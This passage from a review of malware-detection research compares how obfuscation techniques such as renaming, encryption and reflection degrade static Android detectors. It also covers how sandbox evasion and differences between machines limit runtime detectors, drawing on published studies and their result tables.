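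They also measured how much the detectors deteriorate without added obfuscation. On apps from 2016 to 2019, Drebin caught 78.7% of the malware and flagged 17.1% of the benign apps, slightly worse than its result against all the obfuscation at once. MaMaDroid caught 72.1% of the malware, a much smaller drop than obfuscation caused. Drebin users therefore have as much reason to retrain it on recent apps as to worry about obfuscation, but obfuscation is the larger threat to MaMaDroid.

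### Twelve detectors and eight changes

Gao and colleagues published their comparison of 12 detectors, including their own, EFCG, in 2024. They trained the detectors on about 12,300 apps from 2016 to 2020, split almost evenly between malware and benign apps, and every detector reached an F1 of at least 0.93 on unaltered apps. They then applied eight changes, one at a time, to a balanced set of 1,600 test apps. The mildest, rebuilding, only disassembles and reassembles the bytecode, a step the other seven also include.

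They report each effect as the percentage of the original F1 that a detector lost. For instance, a fall from 0.95 to 0.76 is a loss of 20%. The table gives five of the eight changes for some of the detectors. MalScan measures how central sensitive API calls are in the call graph. ImgDroid and MDMC turn the bytecode into a picture and classify it with a neural network made for images.

| Detector | Rebuilding only | Class renaming | String encryption | Call indirection | Reflection |
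|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| RevealDroid | 0.6% | −0.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| MaMaDroid, family mode | 0.6% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 52.2% | 13.9% |
| MaMaDroid, package mode | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| MalScan | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| ImgDroid | 24.6% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| MDMC | 14.4% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 19.2% |

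The image-based detectors did worst, with an average loss of 25.5% across the eight changes. Rebuilding alone lowered ImgDroid's F1 by almost a quarter because it changes the layout of the bytecode file, and therefore the image, even though the app's code does the same thing. These detectors were also the fastest, at under two seconds per app, and Gao and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter, then rechecking the apps they pass with a more robust detector.

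None of the five detectors that use lists of strings, such as permissions and API calls, lost more than 1.7%. Among the graph-based detectors, the family mode of MaMaDroid was by far the most fragile. The researchers also tried it with APIGraph, which groups Android functions with related meanings, and its loss under call indirection fell from 52.2% to 24.7%. For the package mode, their discussion gives a loss of 8.63% under call indirection, but their table lists that figure for MalScan and 5.30% for the package mode.

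### Why reflection had so little effect

Drebin lost 0.21% of its F1 under reflection, equivalent to about three of the 1,600 verdicts. It lost the same share when the researchers only rebuilt the apps. The other four string-based detectors also lost as much from rebuilding alone as they did under reflection, so reflection had no measurable effect beyond that of rebuilding.

The likely reason is that the tool used reflection sparingly, since Gao and colleagues found that it changed the number of call-graph edges by less than 0.2%. It may have hidden more calls than that, because each hidden call removes an edge and the lookup that replaces it can add another. The 13.9% loss in MaMaDroid's family mode is also evidence of this. Still, the lists of API calls evidently kept nearly everything the string-based detectors needed. The test gives little evidence of how detectors would handle an app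 that hides a large share of its calls, or the few calls that most affect the verdict. Such apps are a realistic concern, because static tools could not read most of the reflective targets that Dong and colleagues examined in real malware.

### FrameDroid

Liu and colleagues criticised the use of balanced data in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. Their own comparison, which first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2026, uses FrameDroid, a framework they built to extract every detector's features with the same tool. They trained 12 detectors on apps from 2011 to 2020, 10% of which were malware, and obfuscated the test apps in four ways. The tool could not process every app in all four ways, which left 1,303 of the 2,000 test apps.

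The table gives the F1 scores. Two of the detectors are unnamed. McLaughlin and colleagues' detector applies an image-style neural network to opcodes, and Kim and colleagues' detector combines seven kinds of feature.

| Detector | Main features | Original | Renaming | Resource encryption | Code modification | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Seven kinds, from manifest and code | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
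| HinDroid | API calls and relations between them | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| McLaughlin | Opcodes | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.175 | 0.727 |
| Drebin | Permissions, API calls, other strings | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| HomDroid | Call graph | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| Xmal | Permissions, selected API calls | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| DeepRefiner | Bytecode, manifest, resources | 0.692 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.297 | 0.612 |
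| MalScan | Call graph | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| MSDroid | Call graph, opcodes, permissions | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| MaMaDroid | Call-graph probabilities | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |
| RAMDA | Permissions, events, selected API calls | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| SDAC | Sequences of API calls | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.552 |

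Code modification did the most damage to detectors that learn from the arrangement of the code. Afterward, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.150 and McLaughlin's detector had 0.175, both slightly below the 0.18 or so that flagging every app would give on a test with 10% malware.

The scores of Xmal and RAMDA stayed the same to three decimal places throughout. Liu and colleagues explain that both detectors check whether an app contains API calls from a hand-picked list, most of them functions of Android itself. Renaming and rearranging the app's own code leave such calls in place, though reflection could hide them. Since the scores didn't change, the obfuscation tool probably did not hide the listed calls, just as the tool in the other comparison seems not to have hidden most of the calls Drebin relied on.

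A detector's score can be stable but low. RAMDA had the second-lowest F1 on the original apps, and HinDroid's worst result (0.735) was better than any result from RAMDA or Xmal. Kim's detector had the highest original score, but resource encryption reduced its F1 by nearly a quarter. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test set probably contained only about 130 malicious apps. HomDroid's apparent improvement under renaming, from 0.729 to 0.751, could come from changed verdicts on a few apps.

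### Comparing the Android results

The three Android studies differ in several ways that affect their scores.

| Study | Dates of apps | Malware in training data | Obfuscated test apps | Changes | Obfuscation tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molina-Coronado and colleagues | 2012–2015 | 50% | A tenth of the collection, including training apps | Three groups, separately and together | Two |
| Gao and colleagues | 2016–2020 | About 50% | 1,600, separate from training | Eight, separately | One, with a second as a check |
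| Liu and colleagues | 2011–2020 | 10% | 1,303, separate from training | Four, separately | One |

In all three studies, MaMaDroid lost much more than Drebin when the tools changed the structure of the code, and Drebin's detection rate and F1 hardly changed. Detectors that learn from raw instructions also did badly in every study, whether the instructions were represented as opcodes, blocks or images. These findings are fairly secure, since they hold across different apps, class balances and rebuilt versions of the detectors. All three teams also obfuscated benign apps along with the malware, so a detector could not score well just by spotting the obfuscator.

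The criticism of balanced test data holds for false alarms but matters much less for missed malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and obfuscation raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. Its F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.88 on a balanced test, a loss of about 5%, but from 0.77 to 0.55 on a test with 10% malware, a loss of 28%. If the detection rate instead drops from 90% to 45% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, F1 falls by 35% on the balanced test and 38% on the test with 10% malware. Drebin's false alarms could therefore have risen noticeably even though Gao and colleagues measured losses of under 2%, while the heavy losses of MaMaDroid's family mode would be serious at any class balance.

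The studies' results differ most on how encryption affects Drebin. String encryption lowered its F1 by 0.2% in the test by Gao and colleagues, and resource encryption lowered it by about 4% in FrameDroid. In the eight-detector study by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, encryption lowered Drebin's detection rate by more than 21 points and raised its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 13.8%. That study encrypted native libraries and other bundled files as well as strings, but Drebin doesn't read those files, so the extra encryption can't explain the gap. Its training set was about half the size of Gao and colleagues', and its apps were older. Either difference could have made its version of Drebin depend more on strings such as web addresses, and differences between the obfuscation tools may have added to the gap.

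## 2024 to 2026: why tests of the same technique give different results

The comparisons of the early 2020s used one or two obfuscation tools each, so a detector's score depended partly on how those tools work. Molina-Coronado and colleagues measured this dependence in *Light up that Droid!* (2025) by applying the same techniques with three open-source tools and comparing the effects on each kind of static feature. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives further reasons for conflicting results, including how a detector labels the parts of a program, how researchers separate training apps from test apps, and whether the training data is labeled correctly.

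### Two measures of the effect

The 2025 study by Molina-Coronado and colleagues used AndroZoo apps flagged by at least seven VirusTotal scanners or by none, and left out apps that already showed signs of obfuscation. They sorted the static features into seven families: permissions, app components, API functions, runs of two opcodes, text strings, properties of the packaged files, and an "ad hoc" group from earlier detectors, such as data flows and resolved reflective calls. They trained one random forest on each family, using 2,556 unobfuscated apps.

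*Feature persistence* is the share of an app's features that stay the same after obfuscation. If F is the set of features an app has before and F′ the set it has afterwards, then

persistence = |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|,

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For features that are counts, it is the share of counts that stay exactly the same, so a count that rises from 5 to 6 lowers persistence as much as one that rises from 5 to 500.

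*Prediction insensitivity* applies the same formula to a classifier's verdicts. The published figures are consistent with counting only the apps that the classifier flags as malware. If it flags 100 apps before obfuscation and 70 afterwards, with 60 flagged both times, then 110 apps are flagged at least once and insensitivity is 60/110, or about 0.55. The measure doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are correct, so a classifier that flags the same harmless apps both times gets a perfect score.

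### One technique, three tools

The tools disagreed sharply on reflection. The table shows the results for API functions, with the tools labelled A, B and C.

| Tool | Persistence of API features | Insensitivity of the API classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.49 | 1.00 |

If obfuscation only removed alarms, an insensitivity of 0.31 would mean that 69 of every 100 apps the classifier had flagged now passed as benign. A team that tested only with tool B would conclude that reflection makes API features useless, while a team that tested only with tool C would conclude that it has no effect on them.

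Molina-Coronado and colleagues read the tools' code to find out why. Tool B rewrites every call whose package is on a fixed list, while the other two check each call first and rewrite fewer. Tool C's low persistence probably has another cause, since it was also 0.49 under call indirection. The study found that, when applying call indirection, some tools put their intermediate functions into copies of Android library code inside the app, and the feature extraction then counted those functions as API functions.

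Renaming produced a similar split. With one tool, only 22% of component features stayed the same, and the component classifier's insensitivity was 0.51. With another, the figures were 100% and 1.00 after rounding. The first tool renames everything in the package by default, including library code, while the second is designed to leave library code alone.

With every tool that worked, call indirection changed none of the API classifier's verdicts, and string encryption badly disrupted the string classifier (insensitivity was 0.30 for one tool and 0.08 for the other). These findings are much safer to generalise than any single figure for reflection.

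### Why persistence does not predict verdicts

Suppose the fake game uses 100 API functions and a classifier flags it mainly because it calls sendTextMessage(). One tool hides that call by reflection, which adds three lookup functions. The two versions share 99 of 103 features, so persistence is 0.96, yet the classifier now labels the game benign. Another tool leaves all 100 functions in place and adds 100 new ones with random names. Persistence drops to 100/200, or 0.50, but the new names were not in the classifier's training data, so it still flags the game.

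Both cases appear in the study. Under call indirection, API persistence was 0.49 with two of the tools, but no verdict changed. Under reflection, the ad hoc features had a persistence of 0.85 to 0.89, but their classifier's insensitivity was 0.24 to 0.62. The next table gives each family's averages over all tools and techniques, and its classifier's error rates on unobfuscated apps.

| Feature family | Persistence | Insensitivity | Malware caught, original apps | Benign apps flagged, original apps |
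|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 86.7% | 15.6% |
| Components | 0.94 | 0.96 | 80.8% | 15.7% |
| File properties | 0.91 | 0.20 | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| Strings | 0.83 | 0.87 | 90.7% | 8.2% |
| API functions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 92.8% | 8.1% |
| Opcodes | 0.75 | 0.83 | 88.4% | 25.2% |
| Ad hoc | 0.72 | 0.54 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

API functions and opcodes have the same average persistence, but the API classifier's verdicts were much more stable than the opcode classifier's. File properties are an extreme case of this mismatch, although their classifier was barely better than guessing before obfuscation, so its instability is weak evidence about useful detectors.

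Molina-Coronado and colleagues conclude that insensitivity is the better indicator of robustness, and their data support this. They also write that high insensitivity implies high persistence, but their API figures for call indirection contradict that claim.

### A detector built from the stable families

The team then built a detector from feature families that met minimum standards for accuracy on unobfuscated apps and insensitivity to obfuscation. Only API functions met the strictest standard. A slightly looser one added permissions and strings, and the loosest also added components and opcodes, which did not improve the detector. The best version used all 683 permissions, the 2,000 most useful API functions and the 2,000 most useful strings, for a total of 4,683 features. The team trained it only on unobfuscated apps, and trained Drebin and RevealDroid on the same apps for comparison.

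| Detector | Malware caught, original | Malware caught, obfuscated | Benign apps flagged, original | Benign apps flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, API functions and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| API functions only | 92.8% | 85.8% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Drebin | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

If 100 of 1,000 apps were malicious, the new detector would catch 92 of them with about 59 false alarms before obfuscation. After obfuscation, it would catch 89 with about 40 false alarms. Both numbers fall, probably because obfuscation removes some of the evidence from both malicious and benign apps, which lowers their scores. The detector does better than one that uses only API functions because it also uses permissions and strings, which mostly remain when reflection hides calls.

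The result is strong evidence that simple static features can still work against these tools, but the comparison somewhat favours the new detector. The team chose the families by their performance on the same original and obfuscated apps it later used for the final test. Obfuscated apps therefore influenced the design, although the classifier never trained on them, and Drebin and RevealDroid did not have this advantage. The percentages also combine all tools and techniques, which obscures cases like tool B's reflection.

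### Apps that drop out of the test

The team applied each technique separately because there were too many combinations to test, and it left packing to future work. Malware authors can combine techniques, and two together can hide features that either alone would leave visible. The 88.9% detection rate against single techniques is therefore likely higher than the rate for heavily obfuscated malware.

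Many apps were also left out of the test because the tools could not obfuscate them. Two combinations of tool and technique failed on every app, and in the rest the three tools obfuscated an average of 85%, 55% and 28% of the apps. Obfuscation failed more often on malicious apps than on benign ones. Molina-Coronado and colleagues suspect that some of the failures were apps that were already obfuscated but that their initial filter had missed. If so, the study measures what happens when someone obfuscates a plain app, a narrower question than how detectors handle the obfuscated apps already in circulation.

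The tools may also break apps, since all three altered library code inside the package. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) identifies the same problem in earlier tests of antivirus engines. Those tests applied several coarse changes at once, so some of the samples the engines missed may have been damaged apps. Passing malware that can no longer run is not a practical mistake, but the test counts it as a miss.

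### VOLTRON: a graph without its nodes

*VOLTRON* (Akdeniz, Yesilkaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a far worse result for reflection. It presents a detector for malware families that are absent from the training data. The detector uses a list of 658 sensitive API calls. For each app, it draws a graph of the sensitive calls the app makes, with arrows showing the order in which the code makes them. One neural network compresses the graph into a short vector. Another compares that vector with those of 30 benign apps and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. If the average score is 0.5 or lower, VOLTRON flags the app.

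Akdeniz and colleagues trained a detector on about 44,000 apps and tested it on 5,229 malicious apps from 54 other families and 5,323 benign apps. They then repeated the test on obfuscated versions.

| Change to the test apps | Accuracy | Precision | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Variable encryption | 96.1% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Renaming | 93.7% | 96.0% | 91.1% |
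| String encryption | 77.2% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Reflection | 51.9% | 72.1% | 4.8% |

The 51.9% accuracy in the last row makes VOLTRON look better under reflection than it was, because about half the test apps were benign and it labelled almost every app benign. The percentages imply that it caught about 250 malicious apps, down from about 4,980, and wrongly flagged about 100 benign ones, down from about 145.

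VOLTRON's design explains most of this. Its graph contains only sensitive API calls, and the obfuscation tool targeted API calls in particular. When reflection hides a call, the graph loses that node and every arrow attached to it. VOLTRON defines malware by its difference from benign apps, so an app with few sensitive calls left probably looks harmless. A 2024 test by Gao and colleagues also used a technique called reflection, but it changed fewer than 0.2% of the arrows in the call graphs, and Drebin's performance barely dropped. The two results are compatible because the tools hid very different amounts of the features the detectors relied on.

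The loss under string encryption is harder to explain. Akdeniz and colleagues attribute it to encrypted API names, but the target's name in an ordinary call must stay readable for the app to run. The decryption code the tool adds is a possible cause, since VOLTRON's list of sensitive calls includes Java's cryptography functions. If the tool uses those functions, it adds the same suspicious-looking nodes to malicious and benign apps. False alarms roughly doubled to about 300, which fits this explanation.

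Renaming lowered detection by about four points, a small change compared with the effect of choosing different test families. In a separate experiment, the team divided the malware families into five groups and tested on each in turn. Detection of unobfuscated malware ranged from 66% to 94%, with an average of 85%. With a different selection of families, detection before renaming could have been ten points lower, and a four-point loss could be hard to distinguish from that variation.

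### Graphs that depend on names

Renaming did much more damage in a study of apps that turn phones into *residential proxies*. Companies that sell this service route their customers' internet traffic through ordinary people's phones, often without the owners' meaningful consent, and criminals use it to disguise where their traffic comes from. The proxy code usually comes as a ready-made component inside an unrelated app. In *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) tried to identify which of eight companies had supplied the code in 3,781 such apps. This task differs from separating malware from benign apps, but it uses similar features.

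Their method extracts a call graph and a graph of the branches inside each function. It gives every node a label and then updates the labels in rounds:

new label of v = hash(label of v, labels of the nodes pointing to v, labels of the nodes v points to).

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code, and even a small change in the input gives an unrelated code. After two rounds, a node's label depends on everything within two steps of it. The app's features are counts of the labels in its graphs.

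Clark and colleagues tried two kinds of starting label for functions. One is the function's full signature, including the names the developer chose. The other omits those names and adds the framework functions it calls and the function's opcode counts. They measured the results with macro-F1, the average of the companies' F1 scores, so small companies count as much as large ones.

The renaming test replaced the developers' names in the extracted graphs instead of running an obfuscation tool on the apps. This avoids the failures and side effects that complicate other tests, but it also leaves out any side effects real tools would have. A model that used full signatures and was trained on the original apps identified 99% of them correctly, but renaming changed 70% of its predictions. Renaming cannot change the second kind of label, so the predictions of the model that used it stayed the same.

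The 70% depends on the mix of apps. When the data included only four of the eight companies, 37% of the predictions changed. One of the four, Luminati, supplied 62% of the apps, and only 0.2% of its predictions changed, compared with 95% to 99% for the other three. Clark and colleagues think the model assigned renamed apps to the largest group, which would make the predictions for Luminati's apps look stable even if the model could no longer detect anything distinctive in them. Similarly, a malware classifier that labels every app benign once obfuscation hides the features it relies on will appear perfectly robust on benign apps.

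Removing names from the signatures, which protects against renaming, lowered macro-F1 on unobfuscated apps. The score fell from 0.950 to 0.908 when apps that shared a code file always stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. It fell from 0.722 to 0.655 under a stricter split that also kept together different versions of an app and near-copies. The stricter split lowered the full-signature score by 0.228, so without it, much of a model's score may come from recognising near-copies of its training apps.

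The arrows in the graphs added little, since starting labels alone scored about as well as labels updated from their neighbours. A version of Drebin that used only features from the code also matched the graph model at 0.951. The renamed model therefore failed mainly because it had lost a list of names. VOLTRON labels its nodes with framework functions and the proxy model labels them with developers' names, so they have opposite weaknesses although both are "graph-based". The name-free labels might not resist reflection either, because they include the framework functions that each function calls.

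### Choosing features with obfuscated samples

Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DWFS-Obfuscation*, used obfuscated malware to decide which features to keep. They began with 747 candidates: 235 opcodes, 426 sensitive API calls and 86 permissions. A random forest trained on the original samples gives each feature f an importance I(f). A forest trained on samples obfuscated with technique j gives another importance, Iⱼ(f). The instability of the feature is

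ΔI(f) = Σ αⱼ |I(f) − Iⱼ(f)|,

where αⱼ is larger for techniques that reduced accuracy more. The final score rewards importance and penalises instability:

S(f) = (1 − βᾱ) I(f) − βᾱ ΔI(f).

Here ᾱ is the average of the αⱼ and β is a setting the researchers choose. Features that score above a threshold go into a neural network that works on the part of the call graph around sensitive API calls.

The method is supposed to give instability more weight when obfuscation does more harm. But the algorithm Wei and colleagues print scales the αⱼ to add up to 1 before averaging them, so with seven techniques the average is always 1/7, whether obfuscation cuts accuracy by 2% or by 40%. If β is 1, importance always has six times the weight of instability.

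One study tested its system on 8,664 malicious apps from eight families and 44,940 obfuscated variants. The system had to identify each app's family, and the test included no benign apps, so it did not measure false alarms. Accuracy was 95.56% on the original samples and 92.48% on the obfuscated ones. A second version of the network recognised about 73% of the obfuscated samples in one family and at least 90% in each of the other seven, so the average hides a considerable weakness in one family.

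The 92.48% is not comparable with the 88.9% from *Light up that Droid!*. Wei and colleagues used features that had already proved stable under the same techniques, while the other detector had no obfuscated samples in its training data. The tasks also differ, since one is to tell eight families apart and the other is to tell malware from benign apps.

The experiment also cannot show which technique does the most harm, because the results for encryption, renaming, reflection and the simplest changes are nearly all identical to two decimal places. Wei and colleagues suggest that the results match because they drew the samples for each technique independently and the chosen features barely react to obfuscation. This does not explain the match, because independent samples would normally give slightly different scores even if obfuscation had no effect.

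### When obfuscation corrupts the labels

Researchers who obfuscate apps themselves usually keep the original app's label. A company that collects malware already obfuscated has to rely on scanners, which may name the wrong family. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) tests how such labels affect a classifier trained on them. The experiment uses 11,455 malicious apps from 74 families, the largest 119 times the size of the smallest. The researchers obfuscated 30% to 70% of the samples, which they estimated made roughly 20% to 50% of the family labels wrong.

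The study compared five kinds of feature, three of them designed to resist obfuscation. With 70% of the samples obfuscated, macro-F1 fell by 0.18 to 0.22 for the resistant features and by 0.13 to 0.18 for the ordinary ones, which included Drebin's. Obfuscation should damage the resistant features less, so wrong labels probably caused much of the loss. Choosing stable features, as the detectors above do, offers little protection against wrong labels.

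The paper's own method, RoMaC, tries to correct the labels. It first trains a model on all the samples and sets aside the 10% that the model fits worst, because wrong labels are usually harder to learn. It then uses the model's confident predictions as new labels for these samples. It gives little weight to new labels for apps from rare families, where confident mistakes are common. Finally, it averages the predictions of six models that give different weight to rare families.

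| Model, with the same opcode-based features | Macro-F1, no obfuscation | Macro-F1, 70% obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.658 | 0.442 |
| RoMaC | 0.794 | 0.528 |

RoMaC scored higher in both conditions, but its score fell more (0.27 against 0.22), so a large part of its advantage comes from handling rare families well rather than from undoing the damage. It worked best when it set aside 5% to 15% of the samples, far fewer than the estimated number of wrong labels. When it set aside half, it discarded too many correct labels and its scores collapsed.

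Wrong family names matter less for a classifier that only separates malware from benign apps. Labels can also be wrong without any obfuscation. Clark and colleagues enlarged their collection by searching for apps that shared a code file with a known proxy app. Of the 1,736 apps they found, 675 showed no trace of the company's code and shared only a common library, such as an advertising package. They removed those apps before the tests described above.

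### Language models and obfuscated code

Finding the obfuscated apps in a collection would help researchers decide which labels to check. Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*, tested whether large language models can find them without special training. They gave the models Smali, a readable listing of an app's bytecode, and asked whether it was obfuscated and with which of ten techniques. The models did much better than existing rule-based tools. On Google Play apps, where the researchers checked the answers by hand, the best settings had an F1 of 0.88.

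The models recognised renaming reliably, but reflection and call indirection less so. Renaming leaves meaningless names throughout the listing, whereas a reflective call or an extra function can look like ordinary programming. The controlled part of the test used versions of a single app, so the ranking of the techniques may not hold for apps written in a different style. The experiment also tested recognition of obfuscation, which is a different skill from detecting malware. Most popular apps on Google Play use renaming, so a model that recognises it still has to work out what the code does.

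## 2014 to 2026: tests of runtime detectors and systems that combine both analyses

The advantage Bacci and colleagues measured for runtime features holds only if the harmful behaviour occurs during the run, the monitor records it, and the program behaves as it would unmonitored. A practical detector must also handle differences between machines, and running every app costs money. Researchers have tested these points on Android and on Windows, where antivirus companies can collect traces from their customers' computers.

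### How much of an app runs

An automated run usually reaches less than half of an app's code. *Glassbox* (2016) describes a system that runs Android apps on real phones, and compares three ways of feeding them input. Monkey, the standard random-input tool, reached 35% of the apps' methods on average, and a second technique reached 37%. A third reached 42% by also supplying realistic data, such as first names and bank account numbers, and simulating system events. Some of the unreached code is probably library code that the app never uses, so a run misses less of the app's behaviour than these figures suggest.

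Runtime malware detection depends on whether the run triggers the malicious code. In *UpDroid*, Aktas and Sen studied 21 families of Android malware that load additional code after installation. Nine families did so as soon as the app started, eleven waited for an event such as a user's input or a system message, and five waited for a certain time. Some families combined these triggers.

Guided input triggers more behaviour than random input. In *DL-Droid*, Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2019) ran 31,125 apps, 11,505 of them malicious, on eight real phones. The phones had SIM cards with credit so the apps could send messages and make calls. Each app ran for five minutes with Monkey, which generates random input, and for three minutes with DroidBot, which chooses each action based on the current screen.

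They then measured each runtime feature's information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether an app is malicious. For the function that reads the phone's device number, the gain was 0.099 with DroidBot and 0.075 with Monkey. DL-Droid, a neural network, detected up to 97.8% of the malware from runtime features alone and up to 99.6% when it also used the permissions that each app requests, a static feature that obfuscation barely affects.

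Running programs for longer probably helps less. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites a finding by Kuechler and colleagues that the amount of code Windows malware executes levels off after about two minutes. A longer run would still be useful for malware that waits for a certain time, but malware that waits for an incoming message must receive it before acting.

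### What the monitor records

Aktas and Sen ran apps in DroidBox, an Android sandbox that logs actions such as file access, network traffic and text messages. DroidBox did not log the event listeners that an app sets up while running. Some of the malware used these listeners to time its attack, so Aktas and Sen had to rebuild the sandbox's copy of Android to record them. Maganur and colleagues write that encrypted network traffic also limits what runtime analysis can observe.

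Sandbox reports are often short. In *One Space, Two Views*, Karbab (2026) collected DroidBox reports for 36,276 apps and found a median of 17 events for benign apps and 30 for malware. A short report can still be decisive. One malicious app's report had only 13 distinct lines, but they showed three text messages going to a premium number and the phone's identifiers going to a server. The fake game would leave a similar report if it sent its messages during the run. Otherwise, the report would contain little more than a game's ordinary activity.

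### Malware that stays quiet in a sandbox

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from a 2022 study of Windows malware that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. The Android studies described here give no comparable figure.

Kaya and colleagues found that evasion can make malware easier for a classifier to recognize in a sandbox. Evasive malware leaves very short traces there, so a classifier trained on sandbox traces learns that a short trace suggests malware. This raises the classifier's score on test traces from a sandbox but causes mistakes on real computers, where very short traces are no more likely than others to come from malware.

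Test collections can also leave out malware that shows little behavior in a sandbox. Aktas and Sen selected apps from a malware-sharing site only if DroidBox had recorded them loading code. Their collection therefore consists mostly of malware that is active in a sandbox, and results on it provide little evidence about malware that is not.

Alzaylaee and colleagues used real phones partly to avoid this problem, since malware that looks for an emulator will not find one.

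### One program on many computers

Even a program that makes no attempt to hide may behave differently on different machines. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured this with traces that an antivirus company collected during 2018. The traces cover 7.6 million runs of 2,424 malicious programs, 1,621 potentially unwanted ones such as aggressive adware, and 22,443 benign ones on 5.4 million Windows computers. Users had started all of these programs themselves, and the company's static tools could not classify them.

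Avllazagaj and colleagues counted the actions in each trace, such as creating a file or changing a Windows registry setting. For each program, they calculated the interquartile range of these counts across runs, which is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles and is barely affected by a few outliers. The median range was 59 actions for malware, 19 for unwanted programs and 8 for benign ones, while an average trace had about 150 actions.

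One reason is that some malware acts only on certain machines. The Ramnit worm, for example, performs a long series of extra actions only when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. An analyst who ran it under those conditions might treat these actions as its signature and fail to detect the worm on most other machines.

The team then tested how well traces from a few machines describe a program's behavior on other machines. File names from one run of a malicious program matched, on average, 82% of its runs on other machines. Adding runs from two more machines raised the figure to about 90%, after which it hardly improved. Folder paths needed about seven machines. Running a program on more machines helped more than running it on more dates. Avllazagaj and colleagues therefore recommend running each sample on at least three differently configured virtual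 machines, preferably seven, and repeating the runs after three or four weeks.

These results are compatible with the argument that obfuscation preserves behaviour. That argument compares an original program with its disguised version under the same conditions, whereas Avllazagaj and colleagues compared identical files under different conditions. A detector can therefore withstand obfuscation and still fail because its training traces came from a different kind of machine. The study's traces lack network activity and cover only Windows, so the numbers may not apply to Android.

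### From the sandbox to real computers

Kaya and colleagues measured how much this matters for machine-learning detectors. They combined part of the same antivirus data, about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs, with traces from two commercial sandboxes for about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs of the same period. They trained three published types of classifier on programs seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones, setting the alarm threshold so that each classifier flagged 1% of the benign programs. The table gives their main results, and its last two rows show the effect of their adjusted training.

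| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |
| Sandbox, adjusted training | Real computers | about 22% |
| Real computers, adjusted training | Real computers | about 52% |

The test set from real computers had about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. A detector trained in a sandbox would catch about 68 of the malicious ones and raise about 81 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. One trained on real computers would catch about 196 with the same number of false alarms. Kaya and colleagues chose the classifiers' settings using scores on the test data, because they had little malware from real computers. The low detection rates are therefore, if anything, too high.

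Much of the drop comes from the choice of programs. An antivirus product first applies static checks, and its runtime detector runs only on the programs that those checks could not classify. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on real computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though every trace still came from a sandbox.

Some benign programs were also hard to classify. Updates to Microsoft's antivirus program looked suspicious, probably because they make sensitive changes to the computer. Earlier studies often removed programs on which virus scanners disagreed. Removing them here would have raised the detection rate of the classifier trained on real computers from 49.5% to 66.9%.

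Sandbox traces also contain misleading clues. In one of the two sandboxes, traces from 9% of the training programs contained a file name starting with "SogouExp", and all of these programs were malicious. The file never appeared in the other sandbox, and on real computers it appeared only in traces of benign programs. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such clues and attribute them to the software installed in each sandbox. A classifier that relies on them has learned features of the sandbox, much as the Windows classifiers of Aghakhani and colleagues learned to recognise packers.

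The team tried to remove these clues by training the classifier to give similar internal representations to two traces of the same program from different machines. This raised detection by only one or two points. Matching the training malware to the families found on real computers raised it by about three points. Detection also rose with more data from real computers, from 35% with a quarter of the training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it.

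The 17% and 49% are not evidence that runtime features are worse than static ones, because Kaya and colleagues could not run a static classifier on the same test set. They had the files for less than 10% of the programs. All of the test malware had also passed the antivirus product's static checks, so the product's static detection rate on it was zero by design.

They also question a 2023 study by Dambra and colleagues, which found that runtime features add little to static ones on Windows. In that study, 93% of the malware samples had been flagged by at least 20 scanners, so most were easy to classify and left runtime features little room to help.

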